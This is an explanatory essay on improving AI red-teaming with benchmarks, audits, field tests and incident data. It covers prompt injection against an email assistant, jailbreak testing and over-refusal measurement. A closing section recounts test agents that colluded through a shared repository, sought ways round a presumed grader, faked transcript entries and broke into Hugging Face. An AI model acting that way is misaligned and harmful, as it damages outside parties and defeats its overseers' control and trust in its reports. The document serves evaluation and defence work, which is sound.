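# How Benchmarks, Audits and Other AI Tests Can Improve Red-Teaming

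## Red-teaming and the tests around it

Red-teaming is the adversarial testing of an AI system to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. Testers act as attackers, for example by trying to talk a chatbot into giving help it should refuse, or to trick a program that acts for a user into acting against that user. The name has military origins. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a tabletop wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colours for their Cold War simulations, and computer security took up the term for staged break-ins. The term became common in AI only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

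The term "red-teaming" lost some precision along the way. In December 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. CSET (2025) reports that most participants agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods and acknowledged that it had no best practices yet. Many people also use the term interchangeably with elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. Elicitation tests whether a model can write a convincing fraudulent email, for example, while red-teaming tests whether it will write one after its developer has trained it to refuse.

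A successful attack proves that a flaw exists but leaves much else unknown. Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads its customers' email, drafts replies and sends them. The assistant has 10,000 users who each receive 50 messages a day, so it reads 500,000 messages a day. A red-teamer hides an instruction in an ordinary-looking message, and the assistant reads it and forwards a private document to a stranger. This is called prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. The red-teamer repeats the attack, and it works 2% of the time.

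The company now knows that it has a problem, but not how big it is. If one incoming message in 10,000 carries such an attack, 50 hostile messages arrive each day and about one document leaks daily. If only one message in 10 million does, a document leaks about once in 1,000 days. More test attacks would give a more precise estimate of the 2% success rate, but the company still wouldn't know how often outsiders try.

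### What goes in and what comes out

A red-team campaign is one planned effort with a set target, team, time and scope. It requires a goal, some level of access to the system, and testers (people or automated agents) who can change their approach after every answer. It produces a set of attacks that worked and, ideally, a record of those that failed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes such findings as evidence about the worst case, which is of little use for judging what a typical user would experience.

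A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, run the same way on many models. For the email assistant, it might be 500 messages with hidden instructions, sent to each new version. The scores can be compared across versions and competitors, unlike the results of a red-teaming campaign that changes course from hour to hour. But a score covers only those 500 messages, and it loses meaning if the messages leak into a model's training data or developers start to tune for the score. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that consistent practices for running benchmarks were only beginning to emerge. The comment period closed in March 2026.

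In a field test, ordinary people use the system under realistic conditions, without being told to break it, while researchers record what happens. According to NIST, the results can show whether using a system did good or harm, how often, and for whom. The participants may not include a determined attacker, so if a field test of the email assistant found no problems, researchers would learn little about prompt injection, though they might learn a good deal about replies sent to the wrong person.

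These methods can give different results for the same product. In a pilot called ARIA 0.1, NIST (2025) tested small applications with fixed prompts, red-teamers and field testers. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, and another had to plan meals around a user's diet. The red-teamers were told to make the applications break these rules, while the field testers just asked for what they wanted to know. NIST combined expert annotations with the testers' own questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The meal planner scored highest under fixed prompts (6.30, against 3.39 for red-teaming and 2.80 for field testing). The television application scored highest in field testing (4.29, against 3.55 for red-teaming and 2.29 for fixed prompts). Red-teaming produced the highest score only for a third application, a travel guide.

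The individual numbers don't support strong conclusions. The fixed test for the television application had only three prompts, and the application's high field score came largely from what users wrote in the questionnaires. Annotators who labelled the dialogues gave the field test and the red-teaming similar scores, 3.58 and 3.75. Still, the pilot is evidence against assuming that an adversarial test is just a harsher version of the others, and that a system which does well on it must therefore be fine in ordinary use.

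*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, describes uplift trials, in which people attempt difficult tasks with and without AI help and researchers measure the difference. The strongest design assigns the AI at random. A trial of the email assistant could ask volunteers to write a fraudulent message in a closed setting, half with the assistant and half with a search engine. Red-teaming does not make this comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears and notes that their reports rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with conventional tools. If the volunteers with the search engine do just as well, the assistant adds less danger than the red-teamer's alarming transcript suggested.

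The word "uplift" implies that people do better with the AI, but they may do no better or even worse. Organisations also disagree on its meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, while OpenAI has used it for gains between one model version and the next, which involve no human subjects.

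### Three activities called an audit

An audit is generally an examination, usually by outsiders, of whether a system or a developer's testing meets stated criteria. Auditors use claims, records and access to reach a judgement, and they give reasons for it. But people use the word for at least three activities, and a developer that has been through one may have learned nothing about the others.

One kind of audit examines the developer's process. *Auditing large language models* (2023) calls this a governance audit and includes the developer's quality management, incentives and allocation of responsibilities. For the email assistant, an auditor might check whether the company ran the two-week red-team campaign it advertises, and whether anyone fixed the problems the testers found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should cover the whole organisation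 because risk comes from the interaction of systems, hardware and management. An accurate test of one component can therefore still lead to the wrong conclusion.

"Audit" can also mean independent testing of the system itself. Outsiders query the assistant and study its answers, some of them adversarially and without privileged access. This is close to red-teaming, but a red team may spend its whole budget on one promising weakness, while an auditor has to reach a conclusion about a standard or a claim that also covers the parts where testing found nothing of interest. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, cite an older warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who believe they are being audited may share less about possible weaknesses.

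Finally, an alignment audit investigates one model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours. Suppose training has left the email assistant with a habit of steering users towards one supplier in the replies it drafts, and it denies this when asked. A review of company procedures could miss the habit, and so could a test of whether the assistant resists prompt injection. The investigators have to look for a problem without knowing in advance what form it takes.

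### Old tests and new bugs

Benchmarks and red-teaming depend on each other, much as testing and bug-finding do in ordinary software. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares evaluation to running unit and regression tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new test cases for them. A unit test checks one small part of a program, while a regression test repeats old checks after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. Both check only for failures that somebody has already thought of. When a red-teamer finds that the email assistant obeys instructions buried in the quoted part of a forwarded message, the company can write a set of such messages and run them on every later version.

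There is some evidence that red-teamers find new bugs. Feffer and colleagues studied six publicly reported red-teaming exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two generations of Claude. Each revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The evidence is limited because the developers had followed no common standard for those other methods, and companies that found nothing new had less reason to publish.

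Turning a successful attack on a language model into a reliable test case takes more work than the comparison with software suggests. A bug in a conventional program usually reappears when someone repeats the same steps, and developers can identify it as a bug by checking the specification. A language model may refuse a request many times and then comply, and CSET points out that people do not agree on what it means to "break" a model.

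### Four problems with red-teaming

CSET sorted the difficulties raised around its workshop into measurement, scope, transparency and incentives. Measurement is the most basic. Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but cannot guarantee that it has none, yet people hear "we red-teamed this model for safety" as an assurance that the model is safe. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that finding nothing can be strong evidence against common harms but very weak evidence against rare ones. The developer's predictions about harm also shape who joins the team and what it looks for. CSET proposes attacking the model both with and without its safeguards to measure what they contribute.

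Most red-teaming exercises are too narrow in scope because they attack a model by itself. The email assistant's worst failure requires a mailbox, a stranger who can write to it, and permission to send, none of which would be present if a team tested only the underlying language model. Verma and colleagues also argue that red-teaming has to cover the whole application. Time pressure narrows the scope further. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) names a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface" as the main objective of red-teaming, but Feffer and colleagues found that testers with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder areas could go entirely untested. CSET suggests limited releases to small groups of users, which would let red teams base their work on real user behaviour.

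Developers limit what they disclose about red-teaming for commercial reasons and because they fear giving attackers instructions. In the six cases Feffer and colleagues examined, only half of the exercises led to public examples of harmful behaviour. One released its full set of 38,961 attacks, and none disclosed its complete costs. Without such details, outsiders cannot tell whether an exercise was thorough.

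A company that pays for a campaign may not welcome its results. None of the six exercises led to a decision to withhold a model. The sample is small, its latest cases date from 2023, and perhaps no finding warranted withholding a model, but Feffer and colleagues also observe that an internal team with conflicting interests may never recommend doing so. CSET considers legal liability as a remedy but notes that the harm done by an AI system's output is hard to quantify.

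Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming a small part of a fuller set of tools. They place it inside test, evaluation, verification and validation, the long-standing engineering programme for checking that a system meets its requirements and serves its purpose. In their scheme, knowledge of how people use a system should set the priorities for attacks on the model, and a weakness found in the model should prompt a fresh look at the risks of the whole system. They write that red-teaming is merely "performative" if nobody tracks the findings, repairs the flaws and checks the repairs.

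Their case rests on systems theory and experience in computer security, not on a comparison of organisations that did and did not work this way, and they concede that the lessons of computer security may not apply to systems that behave probabilistically. They also stretch the term red-teaming to cover questions such as whether a project needs AI at all. That may be sound management, but it makes it harder to tell which test to use for which question, and the argument for a wider programme does not depend on the wider definition. Institutions have so far tended to keep red-teaming and other tests apart. For example, a guide to AI evaluation from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards.

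### The six steps of a campaign

Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions to ask before, during and after a red-team exercise. A campaign can be divided more finely into six steps, and other kinds of tests can help at each one.

1. Choosing the target: the team settles which version of which system to attack and which harms to look for. Benchmark results can show where a system is weak and where existing tests no longer tell models apart.
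2. Writing scenarios: the team states who might cause harm, with what resources, by what route and to whom, which is its threat model. Field tests, usage records and incident reports supply real behaviour to build on.
3. Probing: the testers attack. Trials on a model with a known flaw show whether these testers, with these methods, would find it.
4. Judging success: a person or a program decides which responses count as successful attacks, and the attack success rate depends on that decision. Responses that people have already labelled with care reveal how often the judge errs.
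5. Weighing the findings: the team works out how common and how serious each flaw is, and what its failed attacks mean. Uplift trials bear on seriousness, and statistics on what a clean result can support.
6. Reporting and retesting: the developer learns of the flaws, repairs them and lets the testers attack again. New benchmark items catch the return of an old flaw, and an audit can check that the repairs took place.

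In practice, teams follow this order loosely. Some of the organisations that Feffer and colleagues studied ran a single round, while others used early results to choose which risks to investigate next. With the email assistant, the team would probably return to the second step after a success at the third. If an instruction hidden in a forwarded message works, the team should also try hiding one in an attachment and a calendar invitation before writing the report.

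## Using benchmark results to decide what to red-team

Expert testers are scarce. A virologist or a security specialist can give a new model only a few days, so someone has to decide what they should test, and benchmarks are quick enough to run first. Suppose the company behind the email assistant replaces its language model and runs the old and new models through the same benchmarks overnight. The score for summarising rises from 88 to 90 and the score for persuasive writing from 61 to 64, about what the developers expected. The score for programming unexpectedly rises from 35 to 68. The jump is only weak evidence of danger, but the company can no longer rely on its old red-team findings for anything that involves code, so it hires a security specialist to find out whether the assistant will now write malicious attachments.

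### How scores direct experts

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of this practice. OpenAI's staff usually drafted the list of subjects to test, because they saw the evaluation results first. They considered where early tests suggested greater ability, where earlier models had broken content rules, and how people would probably use the product. Ideally, each subject came with a starting question about what could go wrong, who might cause it and whom it would hurt. Outside experts could then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and bias mattered more.

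Ahmad and colleagues add that whether developers choose human testers or a benchmark depends on how much they trust the benchmark. OpenAI found outside testers especially valuable when a model had a new ability or a new way of interacting with users, and nobody yet knew what a good benchmark would measure. So developers can have reason to assign experts to a subject either because a benchmark score is surprising or because no trustworthy score exists.

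By 2026, developers had set formal thresholds for some scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, lists the biology scores that the company would consider notable. On a test of practical virology questions, the threshold is the human expert average of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. On two long tasks about acquiring a dangerous virus, the threshold is 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.

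Anthropic uses the scores to help judge whether a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It ran expert red-teaming alongside the automated tests, and reaching these levels does not by itself trigger expert work. Anthropic makes a broader judgement about the most expensive work. For example, it may skip uplift trials when a model does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because the results would probably not change its view of the risk. Claude Sonnet 5 could qualify for this exemption, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as less capable than the company's larger models. The exemption saves expert time, but a model that is weaker overall than Anthropic's other models can still be stronger in one dangerous subject, so it would be safer to decide on the exemption separately for each subject.

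At OpenAI, high benchmark scores can lead directly to stronger safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets an "indicative threshold" for each of four biology benchmarks, mostly at the level reached by the top fifth of human experts. Astra passed three of the four. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treated the model as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but acknowledged that laboratory studies with people might later overturn this judgment. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI used both benchmarks and expert-led testing in cybersecurity, where it placed Astra at its highest risk level.

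Benchmarks also become less useful for choosing what to red-team as models approach the top score. OpenAI suspects that two of its four biology tests are at or near saturation and may retire them. Once nearly every model gets the top score, the next one can't produce a surprising gain, so experts have to find the differences between models themselves. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average in virology, but Anthropic's red-teamers found weaknesses that couldn't be seen in that score. Some calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more, some doses were guesses, and the model tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. The biologists' median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

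### Cannot or will not

A model may score poorly on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability and refuses. One of OpenAI's biology benchmarks has 60 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that people normally pick up in the laboratory. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33%, which is well below the threshold of 80%. But it refused to answer 16 of the questions, and when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90.00%. The test cannot show how many of those 16 questions Astra could have answered correctly, so it cannot show whether Astra is able to reach the threshold.

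Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper limit, but it can mislead a team looking for unexpected gains. If a new model refuses more questions than the old one, its adjusted score can rise even if it is no more capable. OpenAI attributes very large jumps in some of Astra's biology scores mostly to safety training.

A better check is to give the same tasks to a version without safeguards, which developers call a "helpful-only" model. Anthropic used one for much of its biology testing because refusals were lowering the scores. Suppose the email company has both versions of its assistant and gives each four sets of 100 harmful tasks. The invented numbers below show how many tasks each version completes.

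| | Guarded version completes few | Guarded version completes many |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguarded version completes many** | Fraudulent emails: 80 unguarded, 5 guarded. The assistant can, but will not. | Harassing messages: 85 unguarded, 70 guarded. The assistant can, and does. |
| **Unguarded version completes few** | Malicious software: 4 unguarded, 2 guarded. The assistant probably cannot. | Private details about strangers: 10 unguarded, 60 guarded. The comparison is probably faulty. |

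The red team should spend most of its time on the fraudulent emails. Only the safeguards stop the model from writing them, so an attack that gets past the safeguards does real damage. Malicious software is a poor target for now, because even after a successful attack the model would write programs that don't work. The team should still spend a few hours on elicitation, to check whether better prompts or tools raise the result above 4, and repeat the test on the next model.

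The assistant usually writes harassing messages when asked, so the red team doesn't need a clever attack to get them. The team should report the problem immediately, then attack the safeguards after the developers have repaired them.

The result for private details looks impossible, because removing safeguards should not make a model less able. Most likely the two versions differ in some other way; perhaps only the finished product can search the web. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that models without the later stages of training are harder to use and may not show their full abilities. Small reversals do occur. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher figure. The red team should give both versions the same tools and repeat the comparison. Until then, it should assume that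 the assistant can do whatever either version has done.

"Without safeguards" can also mean several things, because products have layers of protection. OpenAI switched off the production filters when it tested Astra against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), so the test measured only the trained refusals. If an attack succeeds in that test but fails against the full product, the team knows that users depend on the filters. Ahmad and colleagues also describe a trade-off in timing. Testing an early version gives developers time to act on the findings, but later changes can make those findings obsolete. Testing the released product covers every protection, including action against abusive accounts, but the public is already using it by then.

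Comparing versions can also show how much work an attack takes. CSET suggests comparing the prompts that get past each version's safeguards by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another.

### When the target is stronger than the attacker

General ability scores may also help predict whether a red team will succeed. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as stand-ins for human red-teamers. They gave 22 open models brief extra training to stop them refusing, then tested them against 29 targets, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four published methods to pursue 50 harmful goals, with up to 25 attempts at each goal. For each pair, the researchers kept the attack success rate of the most successful method.

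The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from mathematics to law. Models with higher scores were better attackers (rank correlation above 0.84) and harder targets. The highest success rate against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 0.62, and fell fast beyond that point. The curve fitted the targets with an R² of 0.83 (1 is a perfect fit), but only after they left out four unusually robust Llama models.

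To predict the result for a particular pair, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap between an attacker with score *a* and a target with score *t* as

gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)).

The logarithms stretch the scale near the top, so that moving from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than moving from 0.50 to 0.55. If *p* is the attack success rate, the median relationship across the targets they kept was

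ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The researchers assumed that a human red-teamer would score 0.898. The formula gives that person a success rate of about 64% against a model that scores 0.80, 31% against a model with the same score, and 11% against a model that scores 0.95. If the formula is right, human testers will find fewer flaws as models improve, even if the models still have flaws that a stronger attacker could exploit.

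The general pattern has some support. A curve fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, came close to the success rates against leading closed models that were not used in the fit. But the study included no human attackers, and an exam score is a crude measure of a red-teamer's ability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people carry a trick from one kind of harm to another, and that automated methods do not produce some of the strategies people have discovered. The researchers also tested the open models themselves, without letting them write out their reasoning, but used published scores for the closed ones, so some of the largest gaps may be exaggerated. In a 2026 red-teaming competition, capability and robustness were only weakly linked. The forecast is therefore much better evidence about automated attackers than about people.

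If human testers fail to break a model that outscores them on most subjects, the reason may be the testers' own limits, so the red team should add a strong attacking model before it draws conclusions. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will also need more expertise just to recognise a dangerous answer.

Attackers' benchmark scores can also show when to test again. If someone releases a much stronger open model, the email assistant faces better attackers even if the assistant hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing products when this happens. They also found that a model's success as an attacker correlated more closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering. They suggest the reason may be that attacks rely on persuasion, although their correlations cannot establish that. A company choosing a model to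 attack its assistant should probably look at more than the model's programming score.

### Refusing everything

Three of the four robust Llama models that worsened the fit belonged to the Llama 2 generation, which sometimes refused harmless requests. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this helped make them hard to break. An attack success rate does not show whether a model is careful or just unhelpful. An email assistant that refused every request would be useless, but it would get a perfect result from any red team trying to extract harmful text.

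Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests that sound dangerous. For the email assistant, one item might ask it to warn colleagues about a current fraud and describe how the fraud works. Suppose one version stops 98 of 100 attacks but refuses 30 of 100 legitimate requests, while another stops 95 attacks and refuses 2 requests. The first version would look better in a red-team report alone, but most companies would want the second, unless the three extra attacks it lets through were very serious.

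The same caution applies to published results. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. OpenAI separately tested legitimate requests on sensitive subjects and found that Astra was both safer with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. This makes it unlikely that Astra refuses more of everything. However, the test covered sensitive subjects in general, so it doesn't show whether Astra refuses more legitimate requests from people who defend networks.

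Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. With Fable 5.1, the company knowingly accepted that its cybersecurity filters will block some harmless work while it tries to make them more accurate.

Over-refusals can suggest where to attack. If the email assistant rejects harmless messages whenever they contain the word "password", it may be reacting to the word more than to their purpose. The red team should then try harmful requests that avoid the word.

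### What the benchmarks leave out

A campaign planned around benchmark scores may miss an unfamiliar kind of failure, and the software that red teams use can add to the problem. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that tools built like benchmarks are convenient but have a fixed threat model and set of prompts. For example, a tool that tests whether outsiders can trick an office assistant into leaking data does not fully cover the risk that the assistant destroys something while working for an honest user.

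The obvious answer is to leave part of the campaign open-ended. Ahmad and colleagues describe exploratory exercises in which testers could examine the model however they chose. With DALL-E 3, open-ended red-teaming exposed gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI built automated tests for some of them. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, a failure that few people would have thought to include in a benchmark. These are OpenAI's own examples, and they don't show whether open-ended testers find more failures per hour than testers with an assigned subject.

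Letting testers choose their own subjects does not guarantee a wide search either. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, hurried testers returned to the easy areas, which assigned subjects can prevent. The email company might assign eight of its ten testers to subjects chosen from the scores and let the other two choose their own. It could keep the benchmark results from those two until they had reported their first findings, so that the existing categories did not shape their search.

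CSET also suggests defining what a model may do instead of what it may not. For example, the email assistant could be allowed to read its user's mailbox, draft replies, and send them once the user approves. Any other action would then count as a failure, even if no benchmark has a category for it. This suits a product with a narrow job much better than a general chatbot, because nobody could write a complete list of the answers a chatbot is permitted to give.

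## Using field tests, usage records and incidents to write realistic scenarios

Once a red team has chosen a target, someone has to write scenarios that specify who might cause harm, what they can access, and which outcome counts as a failure. Complaints, logs and incident reports are useful sources because they contain situations that nobody planned, whereas a team that invents its scenarios will look only for failures it can imagine.

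### From a complaint to a scenario

Suppose users of the email assistant complain 40 times in a month about messages it should not have sent. The company collects the complaints together with the assistant's logs, because users can describe the damage but rarely know the cause.

The company then groups the cases by cause. In 22 of them, the assistant confused two people with similar names. In 11, it quoted private text from an earlier conversation. In the other 7, it followed a request in an incoming message, such as one to send a supplier the latest price list. If the company had grouped the cases by damage, it would have put all 40 under "leaked information", which is too vague to test.

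Next, the company checks which of these causes its existing tests cover. Its benchmark of 500 messages with hidden instructions doesn't cover the cause of the price-list cases. In those cases, the senders hid nothing and meant no harm, but the assistant treated a supplier's request as if the user had made it.

So the company writes a scenario in which a user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. In one message, a supplier the user knows asks for the current price list. The assistant can open the file and send mail, and it fails if it sends anything before the user approves. The red-teamers can build on this by making the sender an impostor, or by having the sender ask for the customer list in the same friendly tone.

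Before the red-teamers start, the company should check that the scenario reproduces the original failure. It replays the 7 original messages 20 times each, with the users' permission, and the assistant wrongly sends a file in 42 of the 140 runs, or 30%. If the assistant also fails the invented scenario about 30% of the time, the scenario probably includes the cause. If it fails only 2% of the time, the company has left out something important, perhaps that the real users had already promised the supplier a price list. Without this check, a later version of the assistant could pass the scenario and still have the original flaw.

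Privacy makes the check more necessary. Emails contain private information from people who wrote to the assistant's users and never agreed to take part in a test, so the company has to replace names, sums and subjects before it gives the emails to red-teamers. Any of those changes might remove the detail that caused the failure.

The company can also search its logs before anyone complains. It can look for requests that the assistant refused but carried out once the user reworded them, and for actions that users reversed within a minute. A user may have had a good reason to rephrase, but the new wording still got round the refusal, and the red team can reuse it without having to devise its own. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) observe that many organisations lack the skills to turn such material, including user reviews and requests for redress, into product changes.

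### The same applications, tested three ways

Logs show what people did, but not what they wanted or whether they noticed a mistake. Field testers can answer questions about both. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) proposed using fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing on the same tasks. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

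The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. Television spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. Meal planning stood in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and the travel guide for systems that confidently state falsehoods. An application could break its rules by giving out forbidden information or by withholding information it was allowed to give.

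NIST suggested, for example, that red-teamers try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers first chatted about any topic they liked, then received a goal, such as planning a meal around their own diet. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for three of the applications, with questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers, and expert annotations of 196 sessions.

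On a scale from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), the travel guide scored 0.0 for out-of-date information with fixed prompts, 3.18 in red-teaming and 2.81 in field testing. All five fixed prompts concerned the same trip from Gaithersburg to Baltimore, so they could not reveal out-of-date information about anywhere else. This is a reason for scenario writers to vary the destination before they devise more sophisticated attacks.

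The meal planner's alarming result came from the fixed prompts, where it scored 9.00 for basic functioning, compared with 3.15 in red-teaming and 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators saw, that the model may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The prompts make the last two explanations plausible. Seven of the eight asked about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and several opened with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which make sense only as replies in a conversation.

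The television application shows why user reports are not enough. Its field testers found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but their score for seeing spoilers was 0.0. Annotators who read the field-test dialogues gave it 3.26 for broken rules. The testers may have overlooked spoilers, or the application may have withheld harmless information, which counted as a violation and is hard for a user to notice.

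That application's overall field-test score, the highest of its three, also depends heavily on NIST's use of a median. NIST averaged the annotators' score with the testers' score, and the testers' score was the median of five questionnaire items, 5.00. The mean of those items is 3.33, and using it would have lowered the field-test score from 4.29 to 3.46, slightly below red-teaming at 3.55. A team should therefore choose its scenarios from the individual complaints and pay little attention to which kind of test came out worst.

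In 111 of the pilot's 964 risk annotations, annotators also could not determine whether an application had broken its rules, although the subjects were only recipes, travel and television. A scenario about something as contested as manipulation will need a much more exact definition of failure. NIST also asked red-teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario. Any campaign could ask the same question and use the answers to write scenarios for the next round.

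### Field tests and limited releases

Schwartz and colleagues argue that red-teaming and field testing should be used together. Field testing shows to what extent the failures red-teamers find also occur in regular use, and the findings of each can suggest what to look for in the other. If red-teamers discover that the email assistant obeys requests from suppliers, for example, field researchers can look for such requests in ordinary mail. The red team, in turn, can add medical letters to the private documents it tries to extract if field testers unexpectedly start forwarding them to the assistant.

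Schwartz and colleagues describe field tests much larger than NIST's pilot, in which hundreds or even thousands of people use a system repeatedly over days or weeks, with random assignment and blinding to reduce bias. Repeated use matters because people change their habits. Someone who has just installed the email assistant may read every draft before approving it and, a month later, approve them all unread. A red-team scenario that relies on careless approval could therefore be ordinary after a month of use, even if it would seem unfair on the first day.

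*Reality Check* is a position paper and does not report a trial in which paired campaigns found more than separate ones. NIST's scores compare three kinds of test but do not show whether the results of one improved another. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that people commonly regard this work as slow and expensive compared with benchmarks, and that it needs special infrastructure and rules to protect participants.

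CSET suggests limited releases, which cost less. They resemble beta tests, in which a small group tries new software before everyone else, and are more open-ended than red-teaming because nobody tells the users what to try.

However, a limited release is a poor way to measure rare attacks. Suppose the email company releases its assistant to 500 people for two weeks, and each receives 50 messages a day, so the assistant reads 350,000 messages. If one in 10,000 carries a hidden instruction, 35 attacks arrive. If each has a 2% chance of working, there is a 49% chance that none works, and the company could easily conclude that the assistant is safe. The 35 hostile messages would still be valuable to the red team if somebody recognised them.

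The volunteers may also differ from later users. People who sign up early for an email assistant are probably more comfortable with technology than the average customer, and attackers have little reason to design messages for a product with 500 users. Schwartz and colleagues recommend public red-teaming partly for variety, since members of the public may find unplanned uses, or failures in particular languages and cultures, that experts would not anticipate.

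### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts.

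The agents were taking a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, but all could install software through one shared repository. According to the benchmark's creators, about 30–40% of the practice programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Many agents therefore had a task that was unintentionally impossible.

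On 8 July, one of these agents found that it could create folders in the repository and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a model would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way round this check, which OpenAI had never set up. Some turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find records that explained how the scoring worked.

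On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 took part in the attack, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Early on 12 July, a large share abruptly stopped, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that only one or two agents were previously thought to be responsible.

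The investigation cast doubt on several assumptions that a test designer could easily make. A red team can turn each one into a scenario, provided it runs the scenario in a simulation with no access to the real internet.

| Assumption | What happened | Possible scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sandboxes keep agents apart. | Agents left messages in a shared software repository. | Give many agents one shared service and look for any exchange between them. |
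| An agent with an impossible task gives up or reports it. | Many agents searched for ways to cheat, some of them for days. | Mix impossible tasks with solvable ones. |
| Agents take instructions only from the people running the test. | Agents accepted assignments from one another. | Plant a message in which another agent proposes breaking the rules. |
| A failing test harms nobody outside. | Agents attacked another company. | Put an imitation company within reach, with its credentials exposed. |
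| The transcript records what the agent did. | At least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that agents had faked. | Compare each transcript with a log that the agent cannot alter. |

The faked entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators cannot rule out subtler ones, because a successful forgery would be hard to detect from the transcript.

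A test with the usual number of agents and the usual duration would probably have missed all this. The earliest agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and the first known messages between agents came about 20 hours later. A red-teamer who watched one agent for an hour would have seen only that agent struggling with a hard problem. A realistic scenario needs many agents working at once and enough time for them to find each other.

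### Checking the explanation

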